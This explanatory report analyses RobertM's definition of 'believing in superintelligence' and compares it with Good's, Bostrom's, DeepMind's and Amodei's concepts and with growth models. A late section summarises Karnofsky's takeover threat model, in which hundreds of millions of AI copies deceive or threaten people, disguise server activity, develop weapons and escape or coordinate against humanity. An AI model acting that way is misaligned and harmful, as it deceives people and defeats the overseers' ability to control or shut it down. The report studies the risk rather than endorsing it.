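# What it means to believe in superintelligence

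## The claim in two parts and the terms it uses

Superintelligence means being far more capable than the best humans, or the best human organizations, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built a superintelligent system, but mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether people could and what would follow if they did. The phrase "believing in superintelligence" is newer, and its meaning is less settled. In April 2026 RobertM, a developer and administrator of the discussion forum LessWrong, defined it as believing both that intelligence well beyond the human level would bring large additional power to shape events and that people can in practice build a system with such intelligence. Some people accept both parts and some accept only one. Others expect superintelligent systems to arrive but disagree with the definition.

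### Superintelligence as a level of ability

Most later definitions of superintelligence resemble the one that the British mathematician I. J. Good gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

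In a British television appearance in August 1962, B. V. Bowden dismissed the idea of building a machine only as clever as a person, because people can already produce human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He took an existing estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested that the ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that this value could be positive or negative, because the machine might also make the human race redundant.

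Good's few pages thus contain a definition, a forecast of effects and an estimate of cost, and he did not always keep them separate. His definition specifies only how well an ultraintelligent machine thinks, yet he wrote that such a machine is worth far more than Keynes "by definition". The worth of its thinking depends on everything it takes to turn a good idea into a result, which no definition can settle.

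The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word "superintelligence" its usual meaning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, general wisdom and creative work in science. He left open whether the intellect would be conscious and whether it would run on a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but in his view they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He argued separately about when superintelligence would arrive, using estimates of the brain's processing power and of the growth of computer hardware.

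In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which Grace (2014) summarized for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It is good at work that splits into parallel pieces, and people can improve it by adding more intellects or organizing them better. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans do things that other animals cannot.

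The forms differ in what they can do well immediately, which Bostrom called their direct reach. He thought their indirect reach was the same because each could eventually produce the others. Grace applied the distinction to the small task of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times the speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. It is not obvious what ten times the quality would mean.

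The 1998 definition excluded groups, but the collective form includes them if they perform at a much higher level than any existing group. According to AISafety.info's introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent*, Bostrom keeps the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than current human groups, so corporations count as superintelligent only in a limited sense. Having three forms can easily cause misunderstanding. Two people may both expect a superintelligence when one means many fast copies of a good scientist and the other means a mind as far beyond the scientist's as the scientist's is beyond a chimpanzee's.

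*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, has since set a more exact standard. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Systems such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman but only plays the board game go, do not qualify. A single ASI may well consist of millions of copies running in parallel.

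Genewein and colleagues noticed that comparing an ASI with humans is awkward because humans get more capable as their tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by inventing one and asking it. The comparison therefore limits the humans to the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years under that limit, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years would put in 200,000 person-years, about the effort of a whole specialized research field, and the ASI would have to better their result within a year or so.

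They considered a stricter test, under which a system is an ASI only if adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to its performance. They set this test aside partly because it is harder to meet, perhaps much harder, and partly because it could lead people to forget that someone still has to use the system to produce things that humans find worthwhile. A system that matches experts in every field but doesn't surpass them falls between their definitions of AGI and ASI, though they grant that it would arguably also be a form of superintelligence.

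Behind these thresholds stands a formal measure from 2007 by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the report's contributors. An agent's score is its average performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, with more weight on the simpler tasks:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task and the setting in which the agent faces it, V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ. Genewein and colleagues do not apply the score literally. They use it to support their picture of intelligence as a continuum. AGI is some way along it, ASI is well beyond AGI, and at the far end is AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score.

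The sum ranges over all computable tasks, but a superintelligence's effects depend on how well it performs in one environment, the actual world, with its particular physics, laws and shortage of laboratory equipment. A system that scores far above any human on the whole sum could do only moderately better than humans in the actual world, or enormously better, and the score does not determine which. Genewein and colleagues accordingly caution that ASI is neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that even AI progress far beyond the human level would not guarantee that such a system could cure ageing, rearrange matter with nanobots or build a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around a star.

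Public use of the word has been looser. In 2025 Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised "personal superintelligence" to everyone. In September 2026 the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

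### RobertM's definition, word by word

On 10 April 2026 RobertM posted a short argument that many people deal with the AI company Anthropic on the false premise that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes in superintelligence. He defined this belief, "roughly speaking", as having two parts. The first is that "the returns to intelligence past the human level are large", measured by the "additional affordances" that they would bring for "steering the world". The second is that it is "practical" to build a system that has "that additional intelligence". In this report, "the returns claim" means the first part, "the practicality claim" means the second, and "the two-part claim" means both together.

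Economists use *returns* to mean what is gained from putting more in. The marginal returns to intelligence are the extra results from a little more intelligence, with everything else unchanged, and they vary enormously between activities. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned never to lose gains nothing from more intelligence against an opponent who has learned the same. In go, AlphaGo showed that it was possible to play much better than the best humans. The returns claim is that the world as a whole is more like go than noughts and crosses.

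*Past the human level* limits the claim to the benefits of greater-than-human intelligence. Almost everybody agrees that intelligence has been very useful so far, since it explains much of the difference between human prospects and those of other apes. Someone can agree with that and still think the benefits flatten out soon after the level of a gifted scientist.

The phrase is also vague. The human level might be that of the median person, where Genewein and colleagues put AGI, or of the cleverest person, which is the standard Good and Bostrom used, or of tens of thousands of experts in a well-run organization. The higher the baseline, the stronger the returns claim. A lone individual is easier to surpass than Boeing, because no one builds an airliner alone. If the baseline is Boeing or the whole of oncology, the claim is that still more intelligence would open up options that large numbers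 of clever people, working together with good equipment, do not have.

The term *affordance* comes from the psychologist James J. Gibson, who used it for what an environment lets a creature do. A chair, for example, affords sitting. In the definition, an affordance is anything an agent can do in its situation, so a system that could do a great deal but does little still has many affordances. Affordances depend on both the agent's mind and its situation. A locksmith can get through a locked door that other people can't, but only with tools.

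*Steering the world* means bringing about chosen outcomes, even against obstacles and opponents. This takes more than knowledge or accurate prediction. A system might answer every exam question better than any professor and still have little influence on events if nobody acts on its answers and it cannot act itself. High test scores are therefore not enough to establish the returns claim, which also requires that better thinking lead to more control over what happens.

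*Practical* means more than possible in theory but less than about to happen. Possibility in theory isn't enough because it would include AIXI, which is precisely defined and has the highest intelligence on the scale, but which no computer can run. People can only build approximations of it. The practicality claim also doesn't include a date, so a person who expects superintelligence in 2028 and one who expects it in 2080 can both hold it. Bostrom made a related point about hardware when he wrote that we can learn from studies of physical feasibility, at best, what will happen if people want it to, but not when.

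The small word *that*, in "that additional intelligence", does more work than any of the others. It ties the practicality claim to the same intelligence that the returns claim is about. Write A(x) for the affordances that a system with intelligence x would have for steering the world, h for the human level, and b for the highest level that people can in practice build. If more intelligence never leaves a system with fewer affordances, the two-part claim comes down to

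A(b) ≫ A(h)

which is to say that the best system anyone can actually build would have far more power to steer than humans have. Without the tie, a person could accept both parts and deny the conclusion. Suppose that someone thinks slightly superhuman systems are easy to build, and also thinks that large returns begin only at a level that would take a computer the size of the Moon. This person believes in buildable superhuman intelligence, and believes in large returns to intelligence, but the two beliefs concern different amounts of it.

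The older definitions, from Good, Bostrom, and Genewein and colleagues, describe a kind of system, so finding out whether a system qualifies means testing it. RobertM described a state of mind, which is correct or mistaken depending on how much intelligence can accomplish in the world and what engineers can achieve. To "believe in" something can mean thinking that it exists, as with ghosts, or thinking that it works, as with vaccination. People who doubt that vaccination works still accept that vaccines exist. Much of the argument over the definition arose because readers took "believe in" in the first sense, while RobertM had intended something closer to the second.

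### The objection to the label

One commenter on the post asked why RobertM had not simply written that Amodei probably expects superintelligence to have less impact than RobertM does. The commenter had checked how others use the word and found that it means something much smarter than people in Bostrom's book, the LessWrong wiki entry *Superintelligence* (2024), Wiktionary, and a 2023 talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Several of these authors expect superintelligence to transform the world, but none of them includes that expectation in the definition. The commenter could not see how expecting less impact makes someone a disbeliever.

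This is hard to fault as a point about the word. Two people may agree on when a much smarter system will arrive and how much smarter it will be, and disagree only on how quickly it could cure diseases. Saying that one of them does not believe in superintelligence misrepresents a disagreement about its effects as one about its existence. Using the word this way also makes it harder to ask whether a superintelligence might turn out to be rather weak, because the word already implies an answer.

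RobertM replied that he was "sloppily" using "superintelligence" to mean a specific bundle of concepts and beliefs about the world. He claimed that one can model Amodei's behaviour, and to a substantial degree Anthropic's, more accurately by assuming that Amodei is much less convinced of those beliefs than RobertM is. One of them was that a vastly smarter intelligence could develop strong nanotechnology, the building of things with atomic precision, in less than a couple of decades. He said he would gladly use a better term, if someone had one, for the idea that vast differences in intelligence can produce "magical-seeming outcomes extremely quickly", overcoming what had looked like fundamental obstacles to human progress.

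That reply justifies the label by what it helps to predict, and it has some force among the readers RobertM was writing for. The wiki entry the commenter cited shows why. It quotes Bostrom's definition, which is based on level of ability, and within a few lines adds that such an intelligence is likely to be beyond human control, giving no reason other than its intelligence. Readers in a community that routinely makes this inference will take the word to imply effects such as loss of human control. RobertM seems to have relied on this, since he told the commenters he expected most people there to understand what he meant. The shorthand misleads readers from elsewhere, because "does not believe in superintelligence" sounds to them like the opinion that machines will never be much smarter than people, which is not what he was attributing to Amodei.

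The definition had a problem too, not just the label. Another commenter argued that Amodei's own forecast, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", satisfies the definition as written. RobertM replied that he didn't mean this sort of thing. He admitted that his wording "does not conclusively rule that out", said that words are hard, and added that the commenter's complaint should be with the definition.

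The definition allows such cases because it doesn't specify how far past the human level the intelligence has to be, or how quickly the benefits have to arrive. Someone who expects enormous benefits spread over a century can accept all of it. The bundle, by contrast, includes a mind vastly smarter than any human and results that arrive extremely quickly. Anyone who disputes RobertM's view of Amodei therefore has to address the bundle, but a claim that other people can examine has to start from the two parts he wrote down, because he declined to define the rest.

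A further exchange suggests that the bundle includes a third claim. A reader had objected that the evidence fitted a man who believes in superintelligence but would prefer not to use it to reshape society quickly. RobertM replied that nobody could coherently hold that belief with that preference, and that the combination seemed indistinguishable from not believing. This is too strong under the definition as written. Affordances are options, and people can believe they have an option without wanting to use it, as governments can with nuclear weapons. The reply makes more sense if the bundle also includes a view about restraint, perhaps that power on such a scale will not stay unused for long once somebody can build it. That view may be right, but a person could accept the returns claim and the practicality claim and still reject it.

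### Holding one part without the other

The practicality claim is the easier one to drop. A neuroscientist could be sure that a mind far beyond Einstein's would find cures and inventions that no human team will ever reach, and equally sure that nobody will build one. She would accept the returns claim in full, but to her superintelligence would be like a tonne of antimatter, immensely powerful and not worth planning for. Bostrom described a discovery that would support such pessimism, though he thought it unlikely. The human brain might turn out to rely on a huge amount of genetic hardwiring, with a unique and hopelessly complicated inborn architecture for each cognitive function. If so, imitating the brain would not get us even to the human level.

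A doctor who runs drug trials might hold the reverse position. He expects that within a few years a system will think far better and far faster than the largest teams of experts in practically every field, including biology, but he doesn't expect it to change his own work much. To learn whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, he says, one has to give it to people and wait five years, however intelligent the system is. If he thinks that most important problems resemble his, he accepts the practicality claim and rejects the returns claim. He then expects a superintelligence to arrive as Good, Bostrom, and Genewein and colleagues define it, but does not believe in superintelligence by RobertM's definition.

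It is a factual question whether the doctor is right about heart attacks, whether the rest of the world is like his clinic, and whether the neuroscientist is right about the brain. But the doctor's view and the neuroscientist's need separate evidence. Better hardware and a series of successful training runs might change the neuroscientist's mind, but they would not change the doctor's.

Another commenter on the post divided the claim further, into three questions: what levels of intelligence anyone can achieve, how strongly the world resists change even by a very intelligent agent, and whether such a system would have the means to make radical changes, or whether people could agree to hold it back. The first belongs to the practicality claim. The second belongs to the returns claim, and the commenter guessed that RobertM and Amodei differ mainly on this question. The third is harder to place.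 A brilliant system with no laboratory, money or network connection has few means to change anything, however little the world would otherwise resist it, and the people who run the system decide how much of each to give it.

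## How the claim differs from AGI and transformative AI

A person can expect human-level machines within a few years and a changed world soon afterwards, and still reject both parts of the claim. The usual terms for these expectations make this easy to miss because they describe different things. Artificial general intelligence refers to a level of ability, transformative AI refers to the size of AI's effect on the world, and Amodei's "powerful AI" combines a level of ability with a number of copies and a speed.

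### AGI as a level

People who use the term AGI disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. Genewein and colleagues set the level at the median human. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) collected these and several other definitions and sorted them by whether a system must do its tasks straight away or only be able to learn them, and by how wide a range of tasks counts.

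OpenAI's wording sets the bar slightly above the human level, since a system that only equals people does not outperform them. But none of these definitions specifies how much further machines can go, or what they could then do in the world. Someone can forecast AGI for 2028 and expect progress to stop just above the human level, or to continue for decades but bring few further benefits.

A real AGI would perform at different levels on different tasks. Genewein and colleagues note that current models already exceed people in many respects and mainly lack breadth, so the first system broad enough to count as AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start. Anyone who expects AGI should therefore also expect superhuman ability in some areas, though that alone is not superintelligence, as the case of AlphaGo showed.

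Goldfeder and colleagues would rather drop the term AGI. They argue that human intelligence is fitted to the tasks that mattered in human evolution and so isn't general. Magnus Carlsen, for example, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other humans, because it is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better than he does. They propose a different goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also do tasks that humans can't. Because energy is finite, they expect specialized systems to outperform a system that spreads its energy over every task.

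This is an argument against building one all-purpose mind, and it does little to weaken the practicality claim. A large collection of specialists, each better than people at its own work, might together meet the DeepMind definition of ASI, which allows a single system to consist of millions of instances.

### Transformative AI and normal technology

Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who popularized the term "transformative AI" while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition doesn't require any particular level of intelligence. A system somewhat less capable than a person would qualify if it were cheap enough and businesses used it widely enough. A superintelligence would not qualify if its owners kept it switched off.

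Economists define transformative AI more narrowly. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) call AI transformative when it makes capital (machines, software and buildings) a close enough substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own. Like the broader definition, this one is based on AI's effects, but it also specifies the mechanism.

The returns claim differs from claims about AGI and transformative AI because it concerns what the *additional* intelligence would do. Suppose AI doubles the world economy every three years. That growth would support the returns claim if it came from machines that think better than any human, but it would have no bearing on the claim if it came from a hundred billion machines that think about as well as an accountant.

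In 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a rival forecast called "AI as normal technology". Genewein and colleagues summarize it as the view that AI may have profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt without large disruptions. This summary may understate how much change the forecast allows. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity as a normal technology, and it changed nearly everything over several decades, so their forecast conflicts more clearly with sudden change than with large change.

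People who hold the normal-technology view can also disagree about how clever machines will get. The doctor who runs drug trials could adopt the view without giving up the practicality claim.

### Powerful AI and the country of geniuses

Amodei finds the term "AGI" imprecise and thinks it has gathered too much hype and science-fiction baggage. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead defines "powerful AI" as a model, or several interacting models, probably similar in form to the large language models of 2024. In pure intelligence, it is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". For example, it can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.

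In the rest of Amodei's definition, the system can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and it does so with more skill than the most capable humans. It can carry out tasks that last hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each of which takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical world may limit it. The copies can work separately or together, and some groups might have extra training for particular jobs. Amodei summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

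He based the speed on the systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty. He thought larger models would slow this down and better chips would speed it up, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out so far.

This definition requires much more than AGI does, but it doesn't specify what effects such a system would have. Amodei treats that as a separate question whose answer is "not trivial". He rejects both the idea that the system would transform the world within days and the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. The definition also sets a minimum level of intelligence, "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", but no maximum, so a vastly smarter mind would meet it too. His essay, however, is mostly about what a great many minds not far above the minimum could do. In a footnote, he says that AI will keep getting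 smarter quickly, but that factors other than intelligence, such as the speed of experiments, will eventually limit its effect.

### How cheap copies could transform society

Genewein and colleagues give the most detailed account of how AI could transform society without becoming smarter. They call this "Cognitive Industrialization". Falling computing costs would turn the mental work AI can already do into a commodity, just as factories made physical work cheap and interchangeable.

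They begin with three trends from the past decade. Hardware has given about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year. Investment in hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year. Better algorithms have meant that the same computation achieves about 3 times as much each year. Multiplied together, these come to

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to 10. Ten more years of this would multiply effective computing power by 10¹⁰, or ten billion. For each AI instance that somebody can run today, somebody could then run more instances than there are people.

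Investment can't grow at that rate for ever, so they also make the calculation without it. Hardware and algorithms together still reduce the cost of a fixed piece of AI work by a factor of about 4 each year. The cost after t years of work that costs C today is then

C(t) = C / 4ᵗ

Work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and $950 in ten. They imagine that almost anyone could spend a few dollars on the kind of run that now ports a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks, or finds nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafts patches for them. If the trend stopped after five years, the billion-dollar job would still cost only about $1 million.

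Actual prices have recently fallen faster. Genewein and colleagues cite two studies of the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. One found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and the other found a factor of 13. Some of that fall came from competition between suppliers, which cannot keep lowering prices indefinitely.

The costs that matter might fall more slowly than the calculation suggests. Much useful work might need more advanced models, which might use much more computation. In cyber-defence, for example, cheap attacks force defenders to spend more, and a system that was good enough last year may be useless against this year's attackers. Companies might also use the additional computing power for AI research instead of serving customers. If a job still includes a step that only people can do, that step limits how fast the whole job can be done. On wages, Amodei argues that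 while AI does 90% of a job, the people who do the remaining 10% become more valuable.

The argument doesn't require *further* progress in AI's abilities, but it may require some superhuman ability. Some of the runs that Genewein and colleagues want to make cheap, such as one that produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow, did things that very few people could do. Still, the predicted transformation comes from intelligence becoming cheaper and more plentiful, so it would happen even if AI never advanced beyond its present level, and even if greater intelligence would be useless.

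### What growth theory adds

Standard growth theory leads to the same conclusion. In the framework that Trammell and Korinek review, output (Y) depends on capital (K), labour (L) and how productive technology makes each (A and B). At present, capital and labour mostly complement each other. For example, a second lorry is of little use to a firm with one driver. The scarcer factor therefore limits output, and growth in developed countries, at around 2% a year, has depended on making each worker more productive.

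Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. In the simplest case, capital and labour become perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

Here A is the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. If A stays fixed, output grows exponentially because machines build more machines, and it grows quickly unless A is very low or people save almost nothing. If A rises, the growth rate itself rises. The share of income that goes to workers, BL / (AK + BL), falls towards zero. The effect on wages is much less certain, and they may rise or fall depending on the assumptions.

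The obvious objection is that the Earth is finite. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor, which they call land, and let its share of income be 1 − α. Long-run growth in output is then

g_Y = g_A / (1 − α)

where g_A is the growth rate of technology. Before full automation, α covers only capital's share of about 33%, so technology that improves by 1% a year gives growth of about 1.5%. After full automation it covers everything except land. With a land share of 5%, the same 1% gives growth of 20%. Land prevents growth from accelerating without limit, but growth is still more than ten times as fast.

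No term in these equations represents a mind better than a human one. A machine counts as a substitute because it does what a worker does. Trammell and Korinek also show that full automation doesn't depend on a sudden leap in machines' cost-effectiveness. As long as machines that do all work can be built at some price, however high, rising wages will eventually make it profitable to use them.

However, the result that automation leads to fast growth concerns the automation of all production, including plumbing and harvesting. Cognitive Industrialization covers only mental work, and powerful AI has no body. If robots lag behind, a shortage of physical work will limit output, as a shortage of drivers did for the firm with two lorries. Automating research alone might speed up growth considerably if many researchers can usefully work in parallel, but Trammell and Korinek find that it might also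 leave growth bounded. They do not estimate the probability of any of these outcomes. Their models support the claim that human-level machines would be enough for a transformation if they could do nearly all the work.

### Does the country of geniuses count?

Whether Amodei's country of geniuses is a superintelligence depends on how one counts many minds that work together. Take the low end of his definition, with one million copies at ten times human speed. In a calendar year they do

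1,000,000 × 10 = 10 million expert-years

of thinking. The DeepMind standard is tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, or 300,000 expert-years if there are 30,000 of them. The country does 33 times as much in one year, which is also about how long the standard allows it. It could waste 97% of its effort on duplicated work and bad meetings and still match the experts' total.

A big total isn't always enough, because some thinking has to happen in order. If a problem needs ten years of steps that each depend on the last, a million people at human speed still need ten years. But each of Amodei's copies does ten years of thinking in one, so the country can keep up on these problems too. Experiments are harder, because the human experts have ten years to grow cells and follow patients and the country has only one. A mind of much higher quality would have the same trouble unless it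 could do without most of the experiments, and a large part of the dispute over the returns claim is about whether it could.

The country would also have to work together well. Genewein and colleagues see reasons to expect copies of one model to coordinate better than people do. The copies can share goals and exchange information very quickly, and an AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the organization would need fewer layers of management. But human groups also do well because their members differ, and nobody knows how much a group of near-identical models could gain in the same way. The copies could also all have the same blind spots. Even so, Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would not be a step from AGI to ASI.

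So the country of geniuses may well pass their test. In the discussion under his post, *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, RobertM said he excluded it because the accomplishments Amodei expects from it "are not the things you get out of a superintelligence". This is a judgement about results, so it doesn't establish that the country falls short in ability. Amodei may be wrong about what the country could do.

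A commenter on the same post quoted an interview in which Amodei told the journalist Ross Douthat that he doubted "whether the Machine God would be that much more effective" than 100 million geniuses at problems such as those in biology. Amodei and RobertM both expect far more from a country of geniuses than from any existing organization, but they disagree about how much more the best possible system could do. In the earlier notation, A stands for affordances, h for the human level and b for the best that people can build. Let c be the level of the country taken as one system. Amodei accepts that A(c) ≫ A(h), at least if h is a single person or today's research institutions. RobertM believes that A(b) ≫ A(c), but Amodei doubts this for many important problems. Amodei appears to satisfy RobertM's definition because it compares b only with h.

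### Whether quantity can replace quality

This disagreement would hardly matter if enough geniuses could do whatever a much better mind could do. Bostrom came close to saying so when he called his three forms of superintelligence equivalent in practice because each could eventually produce the others.

A famous chess game is evidence against it. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who chose each of their moves by vote. He won after 62 moves and four months, so tens of thousands of weaker players together had not matched one stronger player. But he wrote that no other game had ever taken him so much effort, so combining that many players had helped somewhat. And a plurality vote is a poor way to combine ideas, because it picks the most popular move even if one voter has found a better one. The country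 of geniuses would have better methods, and its members would be closer to Kasparov's level than to an amateur's.

Modern chess programs are better evidence for quality. A committee of Carlsens would presumably play somewhat better than one Carlsen, but few people would bet on it against a program much stronger than he is. The same is true of some problems outside chess. If finding an answer means trying every combination of a set of parts, each extra part doubles the work. The country, which thinks ten million times as much per year as one person, could then handle only about 23 more parts than one person could, since 2²³ is about 8 million. Genewein and colleagues point out that adding computing power is ineffective on problems of this kind, and that people often handle them with good approximations and rules of thumb. Finding a better method can therefore help more than adding ten million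 workers.

Yet a large group of humans wrote the chess programs. None of them could play as well as the programs, but together they created something that could. This is what Bostrom meant by equivalence in practice. The DeepMind test excludes this kind of equivalence by limiting its human experts to the technology of 2010.

The equivalence depends on the practicality claim. Many minds can substitute indirectly for a better one if they can build it in a reasonable time. If RobertM is right that people can practically build something far beyond the country of geniuses, then a country with millions of excellent AI researchers would probably build it too, perhaps quite soon. One commenter on his post called the country "a weirdly early place to stop". It is hard to see why it would stay at Amodei's minimum unless better minds are difficult to build, are not worth much, or are held back by somebody.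 Amodei expects powerful AI to help create still more powerful AI, so he relies mainly on the claim that better minds are not worth much.

His use of the phrase "returns to intelligence" is ambiguous in a related way. He argues that the rate of major discoveries in biology could rise tenfold or more if there were many more talented, creative researchers, and treats this as another way of saying that the returns to intelligence are high. But more researchers of the present standard just means more people, which a country could get by funding more universities. His argument supports high returns to the number of geniuses much more strongly than high returns from a mind unlike any human genius, and the returns claim needs the latter.

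### Catastrophic risk without the two-part claim

A person can fear that AI could overpower humanity without believing in superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky first described what he called the "standard" argument, from Bostrom. In it, a system becomes vastly more intelligent than people, hacks computers across the world, manipulates human psychology, invents weapons that it can build cheaply and quickly, and never attempts a takeover that people could detect in time. Karnofsky expected many readers to find this convincing. He then argued that the danger remains even if AI systems are only about as capable as humans.

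His argument starts from the fact that training a large model costs far more than running it. Using Cotra's estimates for a human-level system developed around 2036, he calculated that the computers used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and could research how to run more copies on each one, so their number might soon reach billions.

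Such a population would have no bodies, and people could try to switch off its servers. Karnofsky thought that this would make a takeover harder but would not prevent it. The systems could pay, deceive or threaten people into renting property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing normal work. They could use a fairly small protected site to make money, develop weapons and direct robots. He compared them to a huge number of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. The comparison suggests that AI systems could be dangerous without being more intelligent than humans.

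Karnofsky set aside the question of whether AI systems would want to do any of this. He asked readers to assume that, for some weird reason, people keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity. This assumption also rules out some AI systems defending people against others. He makes a good case that so many systems could win if they acted together, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are to try. It is reasonable to doubt that hundreds of millions of copies could conspire without anyone noticing, and this doubt doesn't depend on any claim about the limits of intelligence.

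Such a population might itself count as an ASI by the DeepMind standard. Karnofsky could still say that his argument doesn't require superintelligence, because he used the word for abilities vastly beyond those of humans. The argument depends on large advantages from numbers and organization, for which military history offers plenty of evidence. It doesn't require any single system to think better than a person.

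Amodei took a similar position in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He imagined a country of 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten cognitive actions for each one of ours, and wrote that it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He thinks it is a mistake to treat that choice as inevitable, or even probable, on theoretical grounds alone, but he regards the risk as real. He also worries about terrorists getting the country's help, dictators controlling it, and mass unemployment. None of these dangers, including a takeover, requires anything more capable than the imagined country, so he remains concerned despite his doubts about what a "Machine God" could add.

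Some arguments about risk do need both parts of the claim. One is that a single system with little money and few copies could defeat everyone by inventing a technology, such as advanced nanotechnology, that no human team could develop in time. Another is that no human safeguard could contain such a system, because it would find weaknesses that people cannot imagine. Both arguments fail if intelligence far above the human level is impossible to build or brings little extra power, but Karnofsky's argument does not.

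The difference affects what might keep people safe. If the danger comes from the number of AI systems, it helps to limit how many copies run, restrict how they communicate, and keep enough computing power in human hands. If it comes from the quality of a system's intelligence, even one copy may be unsafe to run. The two dangers overlap, because a lone system that escaped could copy itself. Karnofsky also thought that a world with few AI systems might in some ways be more dangerous, since an escaped system would have little competition for servers.

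### The four combinations

Someone can expect transformative AI whether they accept both parts of the claim, either one, or neither, provided that human-level systems are cheap and can do most of the work. The table below includes only people whose own writings support their placement. Good is in the first row because of his forecast and his estimate of the cost. Amodei appears twice because his answer depends on the baseline. The table omits Karnofsky, because he designed his argument to work either way, and Trammell and Korinek, because they analyse human-level automation. Goldfeder and colleagues expect machines to exceed people at anything important but don't discuss how much power over events this would bring.

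| Returns claim | Practicality claim | What a person with this view expects | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | People can build systems with far more power to steer the world than humans have | Good; RobertM; Amodei, if the baseline is an individual human |
| Rejects or doubts | Accepts | Systems go on getting cleverer, but the extra intelligence soon adds little | Amodei, for many problems, if the baseline is the country of geniuses |
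| Accepts | Rejects | A far greater mind could do extraordinary things, but nobody will manage to build one | The imagined neuroscientist; none of the writers above |
| Rejects | Rejects | Machines stay near the human level and would gain little by passing it, though cheap copies may still transform the economy | None of the writers above |

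## How returns to intelligence can be measured

Amodei and RobertM could agree about everything a country of geniuses would achieve and still disagree about how much a better mind would add. Comparing their views requires a measure of what a system can bring about, a measure of its intelligence, and a rule that connects the two. Economists use such a rule, called a production function, to relate a farm's harvest to its land and labour. Amodei drew on the same idea in the interview with Douthat that a commenter quoted under *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*. He said that economists talk about the marginal productivity of land and labour but have never thought about that of intelligence.

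### Total and marginal returns

Write S for a system's steering power, I for its intelligence, and X for everything else it needs, such as time, money, data, laboratory equipment and permission. Then

S = F(I, X)

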